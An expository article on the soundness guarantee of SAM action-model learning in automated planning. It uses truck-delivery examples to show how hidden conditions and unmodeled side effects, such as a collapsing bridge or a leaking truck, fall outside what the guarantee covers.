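# What plan soundness under a conservatively learned action model does not guarantee

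## Learned action models and the question of harm

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. The planner needs an *action model*, which lists the available actions and gives each one's preconditions (what must hold before the action) and effects (what the action changes). People have mostly written these models by hand, but a program can also learn one from recordings of past runs. One family of learning programs, SAM (Safe Action Model) learning, does this so cautiously that every plan from the learned model provably executes as predicted, as long as certain premises about the world and the recordings hold.

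Someone deciding whether a robot may carry out a plan needs to know more than that the plan is sound under the learned action model. A premise of the soundness guarantee can be false, and a plan that executes exactly as predicted can still cause damage.

### One truck, one package

Classical planning is the well-studied basic form of planning. *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms*, by Stern, Lamanna and colleagues, describes it as a single agent acting in a fully observable, discrete and deterministic environment. This means the agent can see every fact that matters, time passes in steps, and the same action in the same state always has the same result.

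A small delivery problem with one truck, one package and three locations (A, B and C) illustrates the parts. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) introduced the problem, and *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) reworked it.

A *fluent* is a fact about this world that the model can record as true or false. The example has seven: the truck is at A, at B or at C; the package is at A, at B or at C; and the package is on the truck. A *literal* is a fluent or its negation ("the truck is not at A"), and a *state* assigns true or false to each of the seven fluents. Only 12 of the 128 combinations are possible, because the truck can be in three places and the package in four. The rest are impossible, such as those with the truck in two places at once. No fluent records the weather, the package's weight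 or the people at C, so two situations that differ only in those respects are the same state. The fixed set of fluents, object types and action names is the model's *vocabulary*.

Three actions are available:

| Action | What must hold before it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Move(truck, from, to) | The truck is at *from* | The truck is at *to* and no longer at *from* |
| Load(package, truck, place) | The truck and the package are both at *place* | The package is on the truck and no longer at *place* |
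| Unload(package, truck, place) | The truck is at *place* and the package is on the truck | The package is at *place* and no longer on the truck |

An action changes only what its effects list. The table is the *real action model*, which by stipulation correctly describes the example's world. Outside textbook examples, nobody has access to the real model.

A goal is a set of literals, and any state that contains them satisfies it. If the only goal literal is "the package is at C", the truck can end up anywhere. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the last state contains the goal literals. Stern and colleagues accordingly count a proposed solution as invalid only if some action is inapplicable or the sequence does not achieve the goal, so a plan that causes damage can still be valid.

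A *trace* (many papers say trajectory) is a recorded successful run, with states and actions in alternation. One of the traces in Juba and colleagues starts with the truck at A and the package at B:

| Action | Truck afterwards | Package afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (starting state) | at A | at B |
| Move(truck, A, B) | at B | at B |
| Load(package, truck, B) | at B | on the truck |
| Move(truck, B, C) | at C | on the truck |
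| Unload(package, truck, C) | at C | at C |

The full recording also contains the false fluents, which the table leaves out. Stern and Juba suggest that one way to collect such traces is to monitor the agent while a human operator controls it.

### A rule for each trip, or one rule for all

The trace contains two moves, from A to B and from B to C. In a *grounded* model, the kind that Stern and Juba's original algorithm learns, these are two unrelated actions, each with its own rule about named objects. Three locations allow six moves, and a hundred allow 9,900. Observing the move from A to B provides no evidence about any of the others.

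A *lifted* model has a single rule for Move, with blanks for the truck, the start and the destination, as in the table of actions above. Every recorded move is evidence for that rule, which also applies to unrecorded trips, such as A to C, and to new objects. Juba and colleagues note that a grounded model for stacking eight blocks is no use for a problem with nine.

The saving depends on the fluents recording every relevant difference between locations, because a lifted rule treats locations as alike in all other respects. If the road from A to C differs from the other two in a way that affects trucks, and no fluent records the difference, the rule still covers that road.

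### Why learn a model, and why from successes only

Writing an action model by hand is slow and error-prone, and Stern and colleagues see it as a bottleneck for using planning in real applications. One wrong entry can ruin a rule. In one of their examples, a faulty rule for Unload has the right effects but requires the package to be at the location already instead of on the truck. In an entry-by-entry comparison with the correct rule, it scores 100% for effects and 50% for preconditions, but a planner using it could never unload a package that is on the truck.

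Learning action models from traces avoids writing them by hand, and researchers are still extending the approach. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (2026), for example, concerns traces that contain very little information about the actions and states. But many learning algorithms only look for a model that fits the traces, which is a weak test. Juba and colleagues point out that a model with correct effects and no preconditions fits every trace the real world could produce. In the truck example, such a model would let the planner "unload" at C a package that is still at A. The traces don't contradict this model because they show only successful runs.

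A failed action often does little harm, because the agent can correct its model and plan again. Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, depends on being able to fail and try again. Stern and Juba address cases where failure is unacceptable. Their example is a team of nanorobots that find a target inside a human body and deliver a drug to it. The robots probably cannot make a new plan after a failed action, and a failure leaves the patient uncured. They also cannot experiment beforehand, since an experiment is itself an action that might fail. Their only source of information is traces of earlier successes.

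Lunar robotics is a less speculative application than medical nanorobots of this sort. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) consider rovers that maintain an uncrewed outpost near the lunar south pole, where a reply from Earth takes about five minutes and none comes while Earth is below the horizon. Pulling a module out of a live power unit ruins the connector, and the rover cannot repair it. Delivered cargo locks in place, so even Unload is irreversible and has to be right the first time. They also cite the Mars rover Spirit, which broke through a sulphate crust in 2009 and remained stuck despite months of recovery commands. They propose verifying an irreversible action's preconditions by measurement before the rover acts. This differs from learning a cautious model, but both approaches address the need to get an action right the first time.

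SAM learning meets this demand by keeping every precondition that the traces have not ruled out. If its premises hold, the resulting plans are *sound*, meaning that each one executes in the real action model and reaches the goal. Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, describe sound models as approximating the true system from below. Such a model includes only transitions that are possible in the true system, but it may omit some of them, leaving some solvable tasks unsolved.

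The SAM papers mostly call this property "safe", which can mislead someone who has to approve a real run. The property concerns only whether the plan executes and reaches the goal, and a plan can have it even if people get hurt. The word "sound" avoids implying that no one will be hurt, and "harmless" can keep its ordinary meaning.

### Two deliveries

Suppose the truck and the package are both at A, and the goal is to have the package at C. The learned model matches the table of actions exactly, as it does in the example of Juba and colleagues after three traces. Two plans are available:

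- by way of B: Load at A, Move from A to B, Move from B to C, Unload at C;
- direct: Load at A, Move from A to C, Unload at C.

According to the model, both deliver the package. Today's package is a machine far heavier than anything in the traces, and the model has no fluent for weight.

The road from B to C crosses an old bridge. Every truck that crossed it in the recorded runs carried a light load. The bridge collapses under the weight of the machine. The model predicts that the truck is now at C, but the truck is in the river and there is nothing to unload. Weight was a *hidden condition*, a fact that changes what an action does but that no fluent records. The proof is correct, but it covers only worlds in which some fixed rule for Move, written in the seven fluents, is true, and no such rule is true of both light and heavy loads on this bridge.

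The direct road has no bridge, but it runs over a shallow water main. The weight of the loaded truck cracks the pipe, which floods several cellars. The truck still arrives, and the package is unloaded. At every step, all seven fluents have the values that the model predicted, so the theorem holds throughout. The flood is an *unmodeled side effect*, a change that an action makes in the world and that no fluent records.

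Both accidents happened because the model omits the weight. On the bridge, the weight changed a fluent that the model records, so the outcome differed from the prediction. Over the water main, it affected nothing in the model, so the plan caused harm even though the outcome matched the prediction.

The model's vocabulary can sometimes describe harm of this latter kind. If the truck ends its trip parked across the ambulance entrance of a clinic at C, the predicted final state includes "the truck is at C", which anyone could have read before the run. But the goal mentions only the package, so the truck's final location doesn't affect whether the plan achieves it.

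Planning researchers have long known that a sound plan can cause harm. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagined a construction robot that fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In another scenario, a software agent follows an instruction to bring disk use below 90% by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. They made the standard classical planning assumptions of complete information about the starting state and fully predictable effects, so neither accident depends on an unexpected outcome.

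Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured how often feasible plans can be unsafe, although for a different sort of planner. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, they had 23 language models write plans for robots and sorted the results into infeasible, feasible but unsafe, and feasible and safe. The best planner, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, failed to produce a valid plan on only 0.4% of tasks but produced a dangerous one on a little over 28%. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Laying it on the table and shutting it in a drawer both achieve the goal, but the drawer, which is safer, takes two more actions.

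The 28% figure is not an estimate for planners that use a learned action model. It comes from language models working on tasks designed to involve danger, with descriptions that left out which actions were dangerous so that the models had to infer it. The method of sorting plans still applies to these planners, though. A program checked each plan against the ordinary task and then against a version with the dangers written in, and a proof of soundness covers only the first check. A planner that looks for short plans and has no information about the child will put the knife on the table every time.

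The bridge and the water main also call for different remedies. A monitor that compares the observed state with the predicted one will raise an alarm at the bridge, though perhaps too late to help the truck, but it will detect no discrepancy at the water main. Gathering more evidence for the theorem's premises before the truck set out would have been worthwhile for the bridge but not for the water main, where the premises were true of every fluent in the model. One kind of problem can lead to the other, since the next Move from A to C may fail if the water washes out the road.

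Whoever approves the plan first needs to know exactly what the theorem proves and on which premises. They next need to check the vocabulary, because the goal, the constraints and the traces are all written in it, and no later check that relies on the model can detect a harm that no fluent can express. The third check is whether the goal and constraints permit a harm that the fluents do express. The approver then needs to check the recorded states for *observation errors* (recorded truth values that differ from the true ones), and to check the state from which the plan starts. The last two checks are whether effects in the world vary with circumstances, chance or outside interference, and whether the traces come from the same conditions as the deployment. The decision to run the plan depends on all of these answers together.

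## What the soundness theorem proves and what it assumes

A SAM learner cuts every trace into single steps, each made up of the state before an action, the action itself and the state after it. Juba and colleagues use three rules to draw conclusions from a step:

- A literal that was absent before the action is not one of its preconditions.
- A literal that is absent after the action is not one of its effects.
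- A literal that is present after the action but was absent before it must be one of its effects.

An action model is *consistent* with the traces if, at every recorded step, the action's preconditions held beforehand, its effects held afterwards and nothing else changed. The three rules restate this requirement. Many models usually meet it.

The learner picks the most cautious of them. For each action, it starts with every literal as a precondition and no effects. These preconditions require, for example, that the truck both is and is not at A, so no state satisfies them and the planner cannot use the action. For each recorded step, the learner then deletes the preconditions that were false before the action and adds as an effect each literal that became true. It doesn't need the rule for ruling out effects, because the list of effects starts empty.

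### Two truck traces

In this example, the grounded learner learns a rule for the truck's trip from A to B. In the first trace, the delivery described earlier, the truck starts at A and the package at B. In the second, also from Juba and colleagues, the truck and package both start at A, and the truck drives empty to B and then to C. The table shows the truth value that the learned rule requires of each fluent.

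| Fluent | Before any trace | After one trace | After two traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck at A | true and false | true | true |
| Truck at B | true and false | false | false |
| Truck at C | true and false | false | false |
| Package at A | true and false | false | no requirement |
| Package at B | true and false | true | no requirement |
| Package at C | true and false | false | false |
| Package on the truck | true and false | false | false |
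| Literals in the list | 14 | 7 | 5 |

The learner needs only one trace to learn both effects of driving from A to B: the truck is at B and no longer at A. It needs more traces to learn the preconditions. After one trace, the rule allows the trip only in exactly the recorded state. After two, it still forbids the trip with the package on board, because neither trace shows that. A third trace, in which the truck loads the package at A and then drives to B, removes this restriction. After all three traces, the rule still requires that the package is not at C.

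How conservative the learned model remains depends partly on the encoding. Stern and Juba represent the package's position with a single variable that has four values (A, B, C or on the truck), so two traces with the package in different positions remove every requirement about the package.

The lifted learner is much faster. Its rule for Move can involve only the truck, the start and the destination, which leaves four candidate preconditions. One recorded trip reduces these to two, that the truck is at the start and that it is not at the destination. The second is true whenever the truck is at the start, so the learned rule already behaves like the real one in every possible state.

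This speed comes from an extra assumption, that an action's preconditions involve only its parameters. Suppose the road from A to B has a gate, and a fluent records whether it is open. If the gate was open in every trace, the grounded learner keeps "the gate is open" as a precondition of moving from A to B. A lifted rule for Move cannot contain that literal because the gate is not one of the action's parameters, so the planner may send the truck to a closed gate.

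### The definition of a safe action model

Juba and colleagues define what it means for one action model to be safe relative to another. For a learned model $M$ and the real model $M^*$, the condition is that for every state $s$ and every action $a$:

$$\text{pre}_M(a) \subseteq s \;\Rightarrow\; \big(\text{pre}_{M^*}(a) \subseteq s \;\text{ and }\; a_M(s) = a_{M^*}(s)\big)$$

Here $\text{pre}_M(a)$ is the set of preconditions that $M$ gives for action $a$, and $a_M(s)$ is the state that $M$ predicts after $a$ is applied in $s$. Under this condition, wherever the learned model allows an action, the real model allows it too, and both lead to the same state. The real model may still allow an action in many states where the learned model does not.

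"The same state" covers only the fluents, so a plan that floods the cellars can still satisfy the definition.

### The proof in four steps

1. **The learned preconditions include all the real ones.** They do at the start, when the list contains every literal. The learner deletes a literal only if it was false before a recorded execution. A real precondition cannot have been false then, because the action ran.

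2. **Every learned effect is a real effect.** The list of effects starts empty, and the learner adds a literal only if it became true during the action. Since only an action's effects change anything, the literal must be one of them.

3. **A missing effect makes no difference wherever the learned model allows the action.** This step takes more explaining, and the example below goes through it.

4. **The agreement extends from one action to a whole plan.** Both models start from the same state. The learned model allows the first action, so the real model does too, and both reach the same next state. The argument repeats for every later action. The last state contains the goal literals in the learned model, so it contains them in the real one.

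For the third step, the truck example gains an eighth fluent, "the headlights are on", which every move automatically makes true. In every trace, the driver had already switched the headlights on before setting off, so no recorded move changes this fluent and the learner does not list it as an effect. As Juba and Stern (2022) point out in *An Example of the SAM+ Algorithm for Learning Action Models*, if a literal was already true before an action, nobody can tell from the recording whether the action would have made it true.

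The learned model now lacks a real effect, but it still makes no wrong prediction. "The headlights are on" was true before every recorded move, so the learner never deleted it from the preconditions. The model therefore allows a move only when the headlights are already on, where switching them on changes nothing.

The same reasoning covers any missing effect. If the literal had been false before at least one recorded execution, the action would have made it true, and the learner would have listed it as an effect. A missing effect must therefore have been true before every recorded execution, so it is still listed as a precondition. If a new trace shows the truck setting off with its headlights off, the learner deletes the precondition and adds the effect while processing that step.

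Stern and Juba express the grounded learner's choice as a pair of bounds. With $s$ and $s'$ as the states before and after each recorded execution of an action $a$:

$$\emptyset \subseteq \text{pre}(a) \subseteq \bigcap s \qquad\qquad \bigcup (s' \setminus s) \subseteq \text{eff}(a) \subseteq \bigcap s'$$

The real preconditions are some subset of the literals that were true before every observed execution. The real effects include every literal that was seen to change, and may include others that were true after every observed execution. The learner takes the largest possible set of preconditions and the smallest possible set of effects.

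The proof uses no probabilities and requires no minimum number of traces. The theorem holds after a single trace, and trivially with none, since the learned model then allows no actions. The proof also shows more than that the plan reaches the goal. As Juba (2024) observes in *Action Model Learning Guarantees*, the whole sequence of states matches the prediction, so a constraint on the fluents that the planner respects also holds during execution.

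### The premises and where the proof uses them

| Premise | What the proof uses it for |
|---|---|
| One fixed model, in the given vocabulary and rule form, describes both the traces and the planned run | Every step, since otherwise there are no "real preconditions" or "real effects" to compare with |
| The traces record every fluent with its true value | Deleting a precondition that was false beforehand, and adding an effect that newly appeared |
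| The traces give every action its correct name | Combining evidence from several steps into one rule |
| An action has the same effects every time, regardless of chance or circumstances | Inferring that a missing effect was already true in every recorded case, and predicting the result in a new state |
| Nothing except the agent's actions changes a fluent | Attributing each change to the action, and predicting that all other fluents stay as they were |
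| In a lifted model, different parameters stand for different objects | Turning a change in a named object into a rule about a parameter |
| The planner has the true starting state | Starting the step-by-step agreement between the two models |

Juba and colleagues consider their simplifying assumptions reasonable for digital environments, such as video games, and for places with reliable sensors, such as warehouses designed for robots, but fewer of these assumptions hold on a public road.

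The assumption about rule form is easy to overlook because it can fail even when the fluents record everything relevant. SAM learning assumes that an action's preconditions are a list of literals that must all hold. Suppose a pump runs if the mains are on *or* its battery is charged. One trace shows it running on mains power with a flat battery, and another shows it running on its battery during a power cut. Each of the two literals was false before a successful execution, so the learner deletes both. The learned model then allows the pump to run with no power at all, and a plan that relies on this will fail even though every recorded value was correct.

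Juba and colleagues describe a remedy for such cases: the learner can treat each "or" statement, up to some fixed length, as a single candidate precondition. The learner would keep "the mains are on or the battery is charged" because it was true before both runs of the pump. This remedy requires more computation and more traces. It also works only up to the chosen length, so someone still has to judge how complicated the real preconditions might be.

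The names of the actions matter because each rule combines evidence from many steps. If an operator's log uses "Unload" both for lowering a package with a crane and for tipping it off the back, the learner keeps only the preconditions that the two have in common, so the rule might omit the level surface that the crane requires. If the log has no action names at all, the learner cannot tell which steps are instances of the same action. Juba explains that the traces are then compatible with a different action at every step. A cautious learner could repeat each action only in the exact state where it had been seen.

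To attribute a change to an action, the learner needs to know that nothing else was happening. *Safe Learning of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations* (Mordoch, Karat and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where several agents act at once. If two agents each perform an action and a new fluent becomes true, the cause may be either action or both. Without any assumption about how the agents' actions interact, the only sound approach is to treat each observed combination as a separate action, which gives no information about new combinations. The paper's algorithm does better by assuming that agents acting at the same time do not obstruct each other or alter each other's results. The same problem arises when actions happen one after another but the recording has no state between them.

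The requirement that parameters name different objects applies only to lifted models. Suppose an action Connect(x, y) joins two junction boxes, but in the only trace someone entered the same box twice, and that box becomes live. Connect might make x live, y live, or both, and the trace fits all three rules. A second trace can resolve the ambiguity if Connect runs on two different boxes, the first already live and the second still dead afterwards. Connect then does not make y live, so it must make x live. For cases that stay ambiguous, Juba and colleagues provide an extended algorithm that allows the action only where its result is certain, although the number of special-purpose actions it creates can grow exponentially.

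Researchers have relaxed other premises in the same way, one at a time. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) covers actions whose effects depend on recorded circumstances, and *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (2024) covers traces with missing values. *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* (Deng and Juba, 2026) covers random effects, provided that each action has only a few possible sets of effects. Each algorithm allows a larger class of worlds, but its guarantees still depend on the assumption that the real world belongs to that class.

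The learner could sometimes detect that a premise is false. Aineto and Scala keep track of every model that is consistent with the traces. If none is left, either the traces contain errors or the real model does not have the assumed form. The basic SAM algorithm does not make this check, and the check would miss the false premise in the pump example anyway, because a model in which the pump needs no power fits both traces. A recorded failure with the mains off and the battery flat would expose the problem, but SAM learning uses only successful runs. Finding no contradiction in the traces is therefore weak evidence that the premises hold.

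### Why a sound learner cannot permit more

The learned truck model contains requirements that are unnecessary in practice, such as the one that the package must not be at C. Juba and colleagues prove that no algorithm can drop these requirements and still guarantee soundness.

They argue that each literal remaining in the list of preconditions was true before every recorded execution, so at least one model that fits all the traces has it as a real precondition, and that model may be correct. For example, the two truck traces are compatible with a truck that cannot carry a load from A to B at all. If that were the case, a learner that dropped the requirement would produce failing plans.

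The theorem concerns models that the traces are enough to prove sound. It cannot cover every model that happens to be sound, because the real model is always sound relative to itself and fits the traces, and it often permits more than the learned one. Aineto and Scala therefore require a learned model to be sound relative to *every* model consistent with the traces. They then prove that the cautious choice of preconditions and effects gives exactly the transitions on which all of those models agree.

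A planner may therefore fail to find a plan for a safe, achievable task only because nobody has recorded the right trace. Permitting actions in more states always requires more traces or a further assumption. An engineer who deletes a precondition by hand because it looks unnecessary is making such an assumption. The engineer may well be right, but the theorem no longer covers the model, which is sound only if the assumption holds.

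### Soundness and approximate completeness

A model that allows no actions is sound but useless. SAM learning therefore has a separate guarantee, *approximate completeness*, which concerns how often the learned model is good enough to solve a task.

This promise is statistical, and it assumes that the training and future tasks are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Given enough traces, the learner has a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of producing a model that can solve at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the solvable tasks from that distribution. The number of traces needed grows with the size of the model. With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both set to 5%, there is at least a 95% chance of getting a model that can solve at least 95% of the solvable tasks.

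The second 95% is the share of tasks for which the model contains a plan, not the chance that a given plan works. If the premises are true, soundness guarantees that any plan the model contains will work. If a premise is false, neither percentage gives the probability of failure.

Soundness also applies more broadly than approximate completeness. It holds in every state where the learned model allows an action, including states unlike any in the traces, while approximate completeness holds only for tasks like those in training. If the truck's new customers want deliveries that nobody has recorded, and the trucks and roads work as before, the planner may fail to find plans more often, but any plan it finds is still sound.

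More traces reduce the number of unsolved tasks, but Stern and Juba note that no finite number is certain to reveal the real model exactly. An action may never appear in the traces, or may appear in too few different situations for the learner to distinguish its preconditions from facts that just happened to be true each time.

### The experiment on twelve benchmark domains

In practice, very few traces can be enough for the learner. Juba and colleagues tested lifted SAM learning on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition, including stacking blocks, the Towers of Hanoi, sliding-tile puzzles, parking cars and delivering packages by truck. For each domain, they generated problems, solved them with a planner that had the true action model, and gave the traces to the learner one step at a time until the learned model was equivalent to the true one.

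A single trace was enough in eleven of the domains, and the parking domain needed two. The number of steps ranged from one, for the sliding-tile puzzles, to 72, for the largest parking problem. The researchers compared SAM learning with FAMA, an algorithm that looks for a model that fits the traces but doesn't guarantee soundness. FAMA also found every true model but often needed more data. On the largest problem in Floortile, a domain with two robots on a grid of tiles, FAMA used 52 steps and SAM learning used 16.

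This is good evidence that the lifted learner's caution need not limit it much when the premises hold. It provides no evidence about whether they hold in a warehouse or on a building site, because the experiment guaranteed them. The true model generated the traces, so the fluents left out nothing that mattered, every recorded value and action name was correct, and nothing outside the model could interfere. The researchers also chose only domains in which different parameters always name different objects.

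The stopping rule also depends on the benchmark, which supplies the true model for comparison. The learned model will not change once it is correct, but it may also stop changing earlier because the observations were not varied enough.

The small number of traces is also partly due to the benchmarks. Aineto and Scala used four competition domains and found that almost all the distinct steps in the original versions had appeared by the second problem. To make learning harder, they gave the actions extra parameters, which increased the number of distinct steps by a factor of 10 to 30. One or two traces may therefore be far too few for a system with more complicated actions.

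## Checking that the fluents cover what matters

Each state in the truck example covers many physical situations. "The truck is at B with the package on board" can be true in dry weather or a flood, with a full tank or a nearly empty one, and whether the package is a box of shirts or a lathe.

Let $\phi(w)$ be the state that the fluents assign to a physical situation $w$, and let $a(w)$ be the situation that results when the agent performs action $a$ in $w$. For one fixed set of rules to be true of the world, as the theorem assumes, any two situations $w_1$ and $w_2$ that might arise must satisfy this condition for every action:

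$$\phi(w_1) = \phi(w_2) \;\Rightarrow\; a \text{ works in both or in neither, and if it works, } \phi(a(w_1)) = \phi(a(w_2))$$

The formula requires that differences the fluents leave out must not affect whether an action works or which fluents are true afterwards. Any difference that does is a hidden condition. The formula does not limit how else the two resulting situations can differ. If no fluent concerns a stream, the formula can still hold when the stream is polluted in one situation and clean in the other. So the vocabulary needs checking both for omitted facts that could change an action's outcome and for omitted things that an action could damage.

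### The bridge and the heavy load

Before crossing the old bridge from B to C, a truck carrying a parcel and a truck carrying the machine are in the same state, but Move works only for the truck carrying the parcel. The condition above is false, so the theorem does not apply. More traces with light loads would not have helped, because each is consistent with the learned rule for Move.

Now suppose the designers had included the fluent "the truck is heavily loaded", and it was false in every trace. The learner would then keep "the truck is not heavily loaded" as a precondition of Move, because no trace contradicts it. If the truck is at B with the machine on board, and the starting state correctly records a heavy load, the model rules out the crossing, even though no trace shows a collapse and the learner was given no information about the bridge. A conservatively learned model can therefore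 protect against dangers that nobody has observed, as long as some fluent has a different value in the dangerous situation.

One extra fluent may not be enough, though. Suppose the machine is still on the ground at B and the plan has to load it first. No trace shows a truck becoming heavily loaded, so the learned rule for Load does not include that effect. The model therefore predicts that the truck will not be heavily loaded with the machine on board, and it allows the crossing. The hidden condition now affects Load instead of Move, because Load's effect on the new fluent depends on the package's weight, which no fluent records. Adding another fluent, "the package is heavy", would prevent this error. If that fluent was false in every trace, its negation stays a precondition of Load, so the planner cannot load the machine at all.

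Lifted rules reduce the protection further. In the lifted algorithm of Juba and colleagues, the rule for Move can contain "the truck is not heavily loaded" but not "the package is not heavy", because the package, like the gate in the earlier example, is not a parameter of Move.

A lifted rule also combines evidence from all roads. Suppose one trace shows a heavily loaded truck driving safely from A to C, where there is no bridge. The learner then deletes the precondition "the truck is not heavily loaded" for every road, including the one with the bridge. Adding a fluent for "there is a bridge between these two places" would not help, because light trucks have crossed the bridge and so the learner has deleted "there is no bridge" as well. The true precondition is that the truck is not heavily loaded *or* there is no bridge, the same kind of "or" condition that the learner could not handle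 in the pump example. A grounded learner has a separate rule for the trip from B to C, so it still does not allow a heavily loaded truck to make that trip.

The table compares the two kinds of model when the truck is at B, the machine is already on board, and the starting state is correct.

| Fluents and traces | Grounded rule for B to C | Lifted rule for Move |
|---|---|---|
| No fluent about weight | Allows the crossing | Allows the crossing |
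| "The truck is heavily loaded", false in every trace | Refuses | Refuses |
| "The package is heavy", false in every trace | Refuses | Allows the crossing |
| "The truck is heavily loaded", true in one trace on the road from A to C | Refuses | Allows the crossing |

An approver who finds a suitable fluent in the vocabulary should therefore also check that the rule for the dangerous action still contains it.

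### The truck that leaks oil

Suppose the truck leaks oil on every trip, and rain washes the oil into a stream. No fluent records the oil, and the leak never prevents a later action.

In this case every prediction is correct. A leaking truck and a sealed one in the same state can perform the same actions, with the same results for all seven fluents, so the condition above holds. The theorem therefore applies and the plan is sound, even though the stream is polluted.

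Conservative learning doesn't help here, because the learner counts a run as a success if its actions executed. It uses trips that spilled oil to delete preconditions, just as it uses any other trip. If the truck leaked throughout the traces, every polluting trip was evidence for allowing more trips. Collecting more traces would increase both the number of correct predictions and the amount of oil spilled into the stream.

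### Why nobody can simply list everything

Choosing the fluents involves a commitment about what knowledge is, and the difficulty of this choice is almost as old as artificial intelligence. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) argued that an intelligent program needs a general representation of the world through which to interpret its inputs, and that designing one involves such commitments.

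Their paper also introduced the *frame problem*, the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged. To prove that one person could telephone another, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With $n$ actions and $m$ fluents, a complete description might need $mn$ such statements. The truck example has twelve grounded actions and seven fluents, so it could need up to 84. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* describes the problem as a roadblock for early attempts to formalize common sense.

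Classical planning omits these statements and relies on the convention that an action changes only what its effects list. In the proof, this means that no other *fluent* changes. A person reading the rule for Move can easily take it to mean that nothing else in the world changes, a much stronger claim that is false for the leaking truck.

The *qualification problem* is the problem of listing all of an action's preconditions, meaning everything that has to be true for it to succeed. McCarthy later illustrated it with a rowboat, which can cross a river only if the oars and rowlocks are present and unbroken and fit each other. Anyone can always think of another requirement to add to the list.

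SAM learning solves part of this problem, since its cautious rule for preconditions means that nobody has to list the conditions. But people still have to list the fluents, and they can always think of another, just as they could always think of another requirement for the rowboat. The learner cannot retain a condition about the rowlocks if no fluent describes them.

Missing consequences resemble the *ramification problem*, the difficulty of stating all the indirect effects of an action. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) cites the qualification and ramification problems as reasons why every model of an open environment is incomplete, whether handwritten or learned.

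### Kinds of side effect

A *negative side effect* is an undesired effect that an action has in addition to its intended ones. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) classifies such effects by seven properties. The right-hand column applies this classification to the leaking truck.

| Property | Possible values | The leaking truck |
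|---|---|---|
| Severity | From mild to safety-critical | Depends on how much oil reaches the stream and who uses the water |
| Reversibility | Reversible, by the agent or with outside help, or irreversible | A crew can clean a road more easily than a stream |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable while doing the task | Unavoidable if this is the only truck |
| Frequency | Common or rare | Every trip |
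| Stochasticity | Certain or a matter of chance under the same conditions | Certain |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | None, since no fluent records oil |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | Does not prevent it |

A side effect that stops the agent from finishing its task is relatively easy to find, because the task fails. Side effects that don't interfere with the task are typically hard to identify at design time, and most of the research in this area concerns them.

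An agent can also observe an effect without having any information that it is bad. The paper gives the example of a robot that detects the scratch it has made on a wall but does not try to avoid scratching it again. A fluent for the scratch would let a planner predict it, but the planner would avoid it only if the goal or constraints required this.

Some gaps in a vocabulary appear only when a product reaches new users. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. Designers who expected people to sleep in beds had little reason to represent a person asleep on the floor. The researchers suspect, without a count to support it, that many side effects are serious enough to need attention but not serious enough for anyone to withdraw the product.

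### Learning about side effects from people

An agent might learn after deployment about side effects its designers did not foresee. Saisubramanian and colleagues (2022) test a way to do this. The agent already has a model that is good enough for its task. It collects feedback about harm, trains a program to predict a penalty for each action in each state, and then plans again with the penalties included.

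The task still takes priority, so the planner may give up only a fixed amount of performance, called the *slack*, to reduce the penalties. An algorithm calculates the slack needed to avoid the harm altogether as the difference in performance between the best plan overall and the best plan without harmful actions. If a robot needs 10 minutes to push a box across a rug and 12 minutes to push it around the rug, the slack needed to keep the rug clean is two minutes. If every plan for the task includes a harmful action, the user has to decide how much performance to give up for a partial reduction in the side effect.

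The researchers compared four kinds of human feedback:

| Feedback | What the person supplies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The exact penalty for a randomly chosen action in a randomly chosen state | People can rarely give exact penalties |
| Approval | A yes or no for a randomly chosen action and state | A strict judge treats mild and severe harm alike, and a lenient one ignores mild harm |
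| Corrections | A better action whenever the agent is about to do something unacceptable | Someone has to watch all the time |
| Demonstrations | A few complete runs of the task | They give no information about states that the person never visited |

They also let the agent explore by itself in a simulator, choosing a random action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. This still requires human knowledge, because a designer has to put the penalties into the simulator.

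The experiments used two simulated tasks on 15-by-15 grids, with five versions of each. In one, a robot pushed a box across a floor where one surface carried a penalty of 10 and another a penalty of 5. In the other, a car could drive through puddles quickly, at a cost of 1 per step, or slowly, at a cost of 2. Splashing water by driving fast carried a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian was nearby and 5 otherwise. The agent could make up to 7,000 queries, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 trials of planning and execution.

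Corrections needed the fewest samples. Random queries and strict approval significantly reduced harm with 500 samples. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but they did not always minimize harm, even when the agent received more of them.

The weak result for demonstrations matters for SAM learning because the traces it learns from are often recordings of a human operator. An operator who knows about the water main under the direct road may always go through B. The traces contain a sign that something is wrong with the direct road, but a SAM learner uses them only to work out what is possible, so its lifted rule for Move will still allow the trip from A to C. The feedback method at least treats a difference between the agent's choice and the operator's as a warning, although it also penalizes many harmless alternatives.

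These experiments show that the agent can learn to avoid a harm under favourable conditions. The side effects were already defined, they always followed from the same actions in the same states, and the simulated feedback was based on where they actually occurred. The agent's state also included the facts that the harm depended on, such as the surface under the box.

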